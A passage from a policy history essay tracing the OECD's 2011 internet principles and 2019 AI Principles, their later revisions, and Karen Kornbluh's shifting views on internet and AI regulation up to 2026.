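People involved in the AI Principles usually cited the 1980 Privacy Guidelines as the OECD precedent. In its May 2019 press release, the OECD said that these guidelines underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia, and gave its corporate governance principles as another example. Dixon wondered whether the AI text would become as influential as the Privacy Guidelines. Marc Rotenberg, who represented CSISAC in the expert group, had called them "the most enduring example" of a forward-looking OECD framework six months earlier (Rotenberg (2018), in *The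 Future of Innovation and Digital Transformation*). His speech also reviewed civil society's long history with the OECD, from encryption in the 1990s to Seoul and Cancún, but did not mention the 2011 principles.

Most of these remarks are about impact. The speakers wanted to show that a non-binding OECD text can end up in national law, and the Privacy Guidelines are the best evidence available. That impact doesn't show that the guidelines were the source of the AI Principles' content, though the case that they shaped it is stronger than the case for the internet principles. The 2019 preamble cites the guidelines, and they have a similar structure, with a short list of duties, including accountability, for whoever controls personal data. According to the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page, the OECD has since published a report that maps one set of principles onto the other.

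Japan's 2016 list is an even closer precursor. It was about AI, it reached the OECD through the meeting that started the work, and four of its eight items (transparency, security, safety and accountability) appear in the headings of the OECD's AI principles. All but safety also appear in headings of the 2011 text. These terms are so common in policy documents that the overlap is weak evidence of influence in either case.

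Scholars outside the OECD have looked for the origins of AI principles in general in sources other than internet principles. In *From Principles to Process*, Yilma (2025) mentions a British set of robotics principles from 2010, the 2017 Asilomar conference on beneficial AI, and the influence of medical ethics. Yilma also found that researchers had paid no attention to how AI principles relate to earlier internet principles.

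### Civil society in 2011 and 2019

CSISAC, which had refused to endorse the Communiqué in 2011, was pleased with the AI Principles. It wrote in *OECD Announces AI Principles* (2019) that civil society groups had "played a key role" in developing them. CSISAC had been in the expert group from the start, whereas in 2011 it had complained that it had too little time to review late changes. The OECD may have learned from that dispute, although none of the officials who described the AI process said so.

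The subject was also easier to agree on, because CSISAC's main objections in 2011 concerned copyright enforcement and what internet providers might do to their customers, and the AI Principles contain nothing comparable. Nobody asked CSISAC to sign the AI Recommendation, which, as Perset stressed, was an agreement among governments, even though the process behind it had been multistakeholder. The 2011 Communiqué had named the outside committees as parties, so a refusal was public. CSISAC had also welcomed the Council's internet Recommendation in December 2011, although the disputed paragraphs were still attached.

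Civil society also did not get everything it wanted in 2019. In his November 2018 speech, Rotenberg promoted guidelines that more than 50 campaign groups had endorsed. He thought their most important item was a ban on "unitary scoring", in which a government gives each citizen a single score for general behaviour. He also wanted a duty to shut down systems that humans can no longer control. The OECD adopted neither in 2019, and Rotenberg continued to call for "red lines" on certain uses of AI.

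The two projects resemble each other most in their multistakeholder method. But the OECD was already working through its advisory committees before 2011, so it could have used the method for the AI Principles even without the internet principles.

### The AI Principles since 2019

The OECD has revised the AI Recommendation twice. In November 2023 the Council changed the definition of an AI system. The original definition covered systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". The new one covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, and their objectives can be implicit. It also adds "content" to the list of outputs so that it clearly includes generative AI.

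In May 2024 ministers updated the principles themselves. They added references to misinformation, deliberate misuse and environmental sustainability, and asked for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. This partly meets Rotenberg's demand on shutting systems down. Ministers also brought back intellectual property, as one of the rights AI actors should protect when managing risks.

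The OECD says that the AI Principles now have 47 adherents, and that the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations use its definition of an AI system in their laws, regulatory frameworks or guidance. The definition is probably the part of the Recommendation with the clearest legal effect, unlike anything in the internet principles, which contain no definitions. The influence of the AI Principles is harder to isolate because so many organisations published similar ones. Kerry and colleagues cite a study that had found 200 sets by 2023.

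In July 2024 the OECD merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments and experts that grew out of a Canadian and French initiative in the G7. The combined body had 44 member countries, including India, Brazil and Senegal; Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026 (OECD).

This machinery matters for Yilma's argument about what AI principles can learn from "internet bills of rights". Yilma uses the term for the many declarations of digital rights and principles that governments, companies and campaigners have issued over the past two decades. Interest in them rose after events such as Edward Snowden's revelations about surveillance in 2013, and then faded. A few had lasting legal results, such as Brazil's internet law of 2014, but most did not. Yilma thinks the same could happen to AI principles. One inventory listed 173 sets of AI guidelines in January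 2024, and their drafters rarely engaged with one another.

Yilma draws four lessons: AI principles need lasting norms, legitimacy, an institution that keeps working on them, and something new to add to existing norms. Yilma therefore wants less effort spent on writing principles and more on a process that clarifies and maintains them.

By that standard, the OECD AI Principles do better than most. They have a permanent committee, a public database of national policies and regular reports to the Council, and they were revised twice in their first five years. The Council set up much less of this for the internet principles. Yilma's lesson about legitimacy is harder for the OECD to follow. Perset acknowledged in 2019 that Africa had not been closely involved, and a body of mostly rich countries still controls the text.

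Continued support from the largest members is less certain. In 2019 American officials were enthusiastic. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, called the Recommendation "a historic step", according to Project DISCO, a technology policy site. Alexander (2019) argued in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* that the OECD was the right place for such work because its members share democratic values. Strickling had made a similar argument in 2011.

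By 2026 the US government opposed global standards for AI. American officials had also opposed an international regulatory regime in 2011, but they offered common principles as the alternative and asked other governments to adopt them. The AI Recommendation is not binding, so the United States can take its present position without leaving the agreement. That position is harder to reconcile with the recommendation that governments promote global technical standards, which the United States accepted in 2019 and the Council kept in 2024.

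## What Kornbluh has said since about internet rules and AI, 2012 to 2026

Kornbluh has moved in the opposite direction from the US government, first on the internet and then on AI. The 2011 principles mostly recommended government restraint, but by November 2026 she wanted Congress to impose binding duties on AI companies and let citizens sue to enforce them.

### The case for intervention

After leaving Paris, Kornbluh worked for the data company Nielsen and several think tanks. At a Washington briefing on 29 November 2018, she said people were asking how someone who had helped make internet policy for decades, and still called herself a booster of the internet, could want more regulation. The Helsinki Commission, a US government body that monitors human rights commitments in Europe, published the transcript as *Lies, Bots, and Social Media* (2019).

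She had answered them that autumn in *Foreign Affairs*. Her article opens with Russian interference in the 2016 US election, China's use of AI to track its citizens, and hate speech on Facebook in Myanmar. The same opening appears in the German Marshall Fund's *The Internet's Lost Promise and How America Can Restore It*. She later adapted the article, apparently in 2019, as *The End of Techno-Utopianism*, also published by the Fund.

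Her main argument there is that public policy made the open internet. The internet grew out of a network the Pentagon built, and government grants supported the inventors of its basic protocols. In the 1990s the FCC exempted internet providers such as AOL from charges that long-distance phone carriers paid, and for a few years it opened the regional phone companies to competition. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which largely frees platforms from liability for what their users post. In 1997 the United States negotiated a trade agreement that committed 67 countries to competition in telecommunications. Kornbluh was partly describing her own work, since she had negotiated early internet policies at the FCC under Clinton.

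She argued that people then forgot all this and came to believe "a mythical, libertarian origin story" in which young men in garages built the internet without government help. Opponents of regulation found the story convenient. Meanwhile, a few platforms came to dominate, and their algorithms chose what people saw to keep them watching advertisements. Congress and the regulators did not update the rules on privacy and political advertising to match. She proposed that governments intervene again "on behalf of openness".

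In December 2010 she had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same history, calling the rules of the 1990s a light framework and wanting the OECD to restate it. In 2018 she told the Helsinki Commission that the Clinton administration had called many of these steps deregulatory when they were really "pro-competition, pro-openness".

She is right about the telephone network, which regulators did force open to others who needed to use it. The precedent is weaker for platforms, because the main 1990s rule for them was an exemption. Her argument also depends on the claim that the largest platforms now control access to the public much as the phone companies once did, which is why she stressed how centralised the internet had become.

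### Her proposals and the 2011 text

At the briefing, Kornbluh said that Young Mie Kim, a University of Wisconsin researcher, had collected online ads from the 2016 election. Some looked like travel ads and showed Paris under Islamic law, with the Mona Lisa veiled. A group called Secure America Now sponsored them, but Kim could not find out who funded it. A watchdog group learned that the Mercer family had funded it, but only because Secure America Now's accountant mistakenly sent the watchdog an unredacted tax filing.

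Most of the proposals in *The End of Techno-Utopianism* are meant to prevent this kind of concealment:

- **Political advertising.** Congress should pass the Honest Ads Act, a 2017 bill to extend television's disclosure rules to the internet. Platforms should also have to make buyers name their donors, verify who the donors are, and publish the information in a searchable database.
- **Personal data.** Companies should need express permission to collect data on people's political and philosophical views and use it to target political advertising, a rule she took from European privacy law. Users should be able to move their data to another platform.
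- **Accounts and moderation.** Platforms should have to remove fake accounts and unlabelled bots. The largest should be open about their moderation rules, and regulators might require some to give due process to users whose posts they take down.
- **Liability.** A "narrow change" to Section 230 could remove a platform's immunity if it leaves up content that threatens or intentionally incites physical violence.

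The liability proposal is compatible with the 2011 principles, in which OECD members affirmed only "appropriate" limits on liability. A government could make an exception for incitement and still say that it followed the principles. But in 2011 the Americans wanted to stop other governments from making intermediaries responsible for content, and Kornbluh was now proposing a small step toward making them responsible in the United States.

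Her position on voluntary codes changed more. The 2011 text had left room for other measures if companies did not cooperate. By 2018 the platforms had set up their own databases of political advertisements, and she told the briefing that a researcher had already found all kinds of problems with them. She could fairly have argued that governments had reached the point where the 2011 text allowed other measures, but she did not, and *The End of Techno-Utopianism* does not mention the 2011 principles.

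Her due-process idea is closer to what CSISAC wanted in 2011 than to what the United States accepted, although CSISAC was mainly worried about copyright, which her proposals don't address.

Kornbluh still did not want governments, or Facebook and Google, to decide what is true. She suggested that platforms label news outlets that follow ordinary journalistic practice, such as naming their editors and separating news from opinion. Nobody would have to rule on individual articles, but somebody would still have to decide which outlets qualify.

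### Goldsmith's criticism

The law professor Jack Goldsmith had published a harsher verdict that June. *The Failure of Internet Freedom* (Goldsmith, 2018) described an American agenda, running from Bill Clinton's second term to the end of the Obama administration, that called for governments to leave internet commerce largely unregulated and not to censor what people say online. The 2011 principles belong to that period and contain a good deal of both ideas.

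Goldsmith credited the agenda with much of the growth of the internet and global commerce, but thought it was failing in every other respect. In his view, the hope of ending censorship had been "delusional" from the start. A government that dislikes what its citizens read can pressure the companies and networks inside its borders. China had done so while building some of the world's largest internet firms, which undercut the American claim that censorship holds back innovation. European governments had also rejected American ideas about privacy and hate speech.

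Goldsmith also accused the United States of hypocrisy for condemning cyberattacks while paying for tools to get around other countries' censorship and mounting a cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme. He argued that the Snowden revelations then gave other governments a reason and an excuse to tighten control of their own networks.

In *The End of Techno-Utopianism*, Kornbluh conceded much of Goldsmith's argument without mentioning him. She agreed that authoritarian governments had learned to use the internet for their own ends, that Russia had exploited American openness in 2016, and that the United States had regulated too little.

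Kornbluh did not accept Goldsmith's account of the original policy. His evidence is strong, because he quotes Clinton and Gore's own 1997 call for a "non-regulatory, market-oriented approach" to electronic commerce. But Kornbluh's examples show that the same administration regulated the networks that carried it. The two accounts are compatible if one distinguishes the phone lines from the businesses that used them.

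They also disagreed about what to do abroad. Goldsmith suggested the United States consider giving up its interference in foreign networks if Russia and others stopped interfering in American ones, though he admitted such a deal would be hard to verify. Kornbluh wanted the government to keep funding tools that help dissidents get online. She has chaired the board of the Open Technology Fund, one of the federally funded bodies that Goldsmith lists as working against censorship.

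She wrote that only the United States could lead in creating a new framework. Goldsmith doubted that it had the power to make China or the European Union follow. Kornbluh also left Snowden out of the essay, and without him it is hard to explain why allies had become less willing to accept American leadership.

### Foreign policy and the White House

In 2023 Kornbluh was the lead author of a German Marshall Fund report, *The New American Foreign Policy of Technology*. She discussed it that March on a podcast of the same name from Lawfare, a national security law site. The Biden administration was using subsidies, export controls and new supply chains to stop rivals from abusing open markets and networks. According to the podcast's notes, this approach could undermine efforts to spread global rules and values (Patja, Lostri and Kornbluh, 2023).

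The notes list a "crucial role" for the multistakeholder approach among the subjects discussed, so Kornbluh had kept the method she promoted in Paris. The 2011 principles included a warning against protectionism in the name of security, but by 2023 the American government was restricting trade in technology for security reasons. She was looking for a way to combine these restrictions with democratic values and human rights.

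She then joined the White House as principal deputy chief technology officer and director of the National AI Office. She led the implementation of President Biden's executive order on AI, according to *Amb. Karen Kornbluh*, a biography from the Colorado technology policy centre Silicon Flatirons. The job ended in January 2025, when the administration changed. Kornbluh has since written that the Trump administration reversed both the order and progress on testing AI systems.

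Kornbluh is now a visiting fellow at the digital rights group CDT, a senior adviser at the Milken Institute, a think tank, and an adjunct professor at Columbia, according to Columbia SIPA's page on her. In a Financial Times column, she described many AI systems as operating in an "accountability-free zone", according to a summary on AI Directory, a website that lists AI products.

### From guardrails to statutory duties

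On a panel in early 2026, published as the Milken Institute's *AI and the Future of Digital Transformation* (2026), Kornbluh explained what she meant by accountability. Lawyers, therapists and accountants, she said, have training, licences and legal duties to their clients because they know things their clients do not. Someone who asks an AI system instead may get cheaper help but loses those protections. She thought much of this "democratization of expertise" was wonderful, and wanted the professions to work out who would be accountable.

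She called AI a continuation of the digital revolution. Computers were widespread in the 1980s, but productivity took off only after the internet connected them. Journalism, she said, was not hit hard until 2007 or 2008. She concluded that AI's effects will depend on both how powerful it is and how businesses use it, and that some of them will be unexpected.

Anthropic and the US Defense Department had just fallen out over mass surveillance and whether a human should stay in the loop. Kornbluh said Congress should settle such questions, not the parties to a contract. She was still fairly moderate about the remedy, saying the public wanted "some guardrails" but nothing that would kill the industry, and she asked for a detailed discussion led by experts.

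She was much less patient by November, when she started a newsletter called AI Accountability Project. Her piece in the first issue, *Democracy should have the keys* (Kornbluh, 2026), attacked what she calls "tech exceptionalism", tech companies' habit of claiming that old rules do not apply to them because they are a new kind of business. Uber said it did not employ drivers, Airbnb said it was not a hotel, and platforms said they were not publishers.

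By 2026 she was counting the last example among the excuses for which the public "paid later", but this fits poorly with her earlier position. Congress itself decided in Section 230 that platforms would not count as publishers, as she had explained to the Helsinki Commission in 2018. She had praised that rule for letting everyone speak online, and in Paris she had defended that kind of limit on liability.

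On 30 November, Kornbluh (2026) declared in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that the experiment in letting AI companies regulate themselves had failed. Her evidence included a Government Accountability Office test in which investigators got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid. She thought neither the voluntary promises the companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 nor those they made at the White House in September 2026 had been enough.

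She then described a new approach, drawn mostly from politicians' recent bills and plans. Companies would have to prove to independent testers that their models meet safety standards. One bill would let the government assign those testers and have them check a model before its release. Technical and national security agencies would have six months to set hazard levels for AI, much as health officials set levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Developers would be liable for injuries they could reasonably foresee.

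This liability rule would make AI developers answer for their own products, so it does not directly contradict the 2011 principles, which protected companies from responsibility for other people's content. The larger change is in who makes the rules. In 2011, companies, engineers and campaigners were supposed to help governments write them. In the 2026 plan, Congress sets the duties, government experts write the standards, and citizens and state attorneys general enforce them in court.

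Her evidence supports the claim that voluntary promises failed more strongly than the claim that an agency would do better. She partly admits this, writing that "industry capture and sclerotic process" had already weakened American regulators. She therefore wants Congress to write specific duties into law, with default rules that take effect if the agency misses a deadline.

She had also become less hopeful about American leadership. She still thought no democracy could regulate these companies alone and that international efforts "go nowhere without U.S. backing", but she now believed a few technology tycoons had captured Washington.

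### Does she link the two sets of principles?

Kornbluh does not appear to have said publicly that the 2011 principles led to the OECD AI Principles. Her most relevant remark comes from the November 2018 briefing, where she recalled negotiating the internet principles and their support for free expression and the free flow of information. She added, "But, unfortunately that wasn't followed up on very much." Her criticism was fair, given how little follow-up the OECD Council had asked for.

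The OECD's expert group on AI was already meeting when she said this, but she did not mention it in her opening remarks. This is only weak evidence against a link, because her subject was online disinformation and the OECD did not adopt the AI Principles until six months later.

In 2026, Kornbluh mentioned neither set of OECD principles on the Milken panel or in the first newsletter, though the panel's moderator introduced her as a former ambassador to the OECD and she listed the post among her qualifications in the newsletter. This silence is more telling because AI was her subject and the OECD AI Principles had existed for seven years. As models for AI rules, she chose American regulation of drugs, banks, nuclear power and hazardous waste.

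Her biographies claim less. Silicon Flatirons and one version of the Milken Institute's *Karen Kornbluh* repeat the claim that she spearheaded the "first global" internet principles. The other Milken version, which she supplied as a speaker, and her Columbia biography don't mention those principles. None of the four credits her with any part in the OECD AI Principles, although that would be relevant to her current teaching and writing on AI policy.
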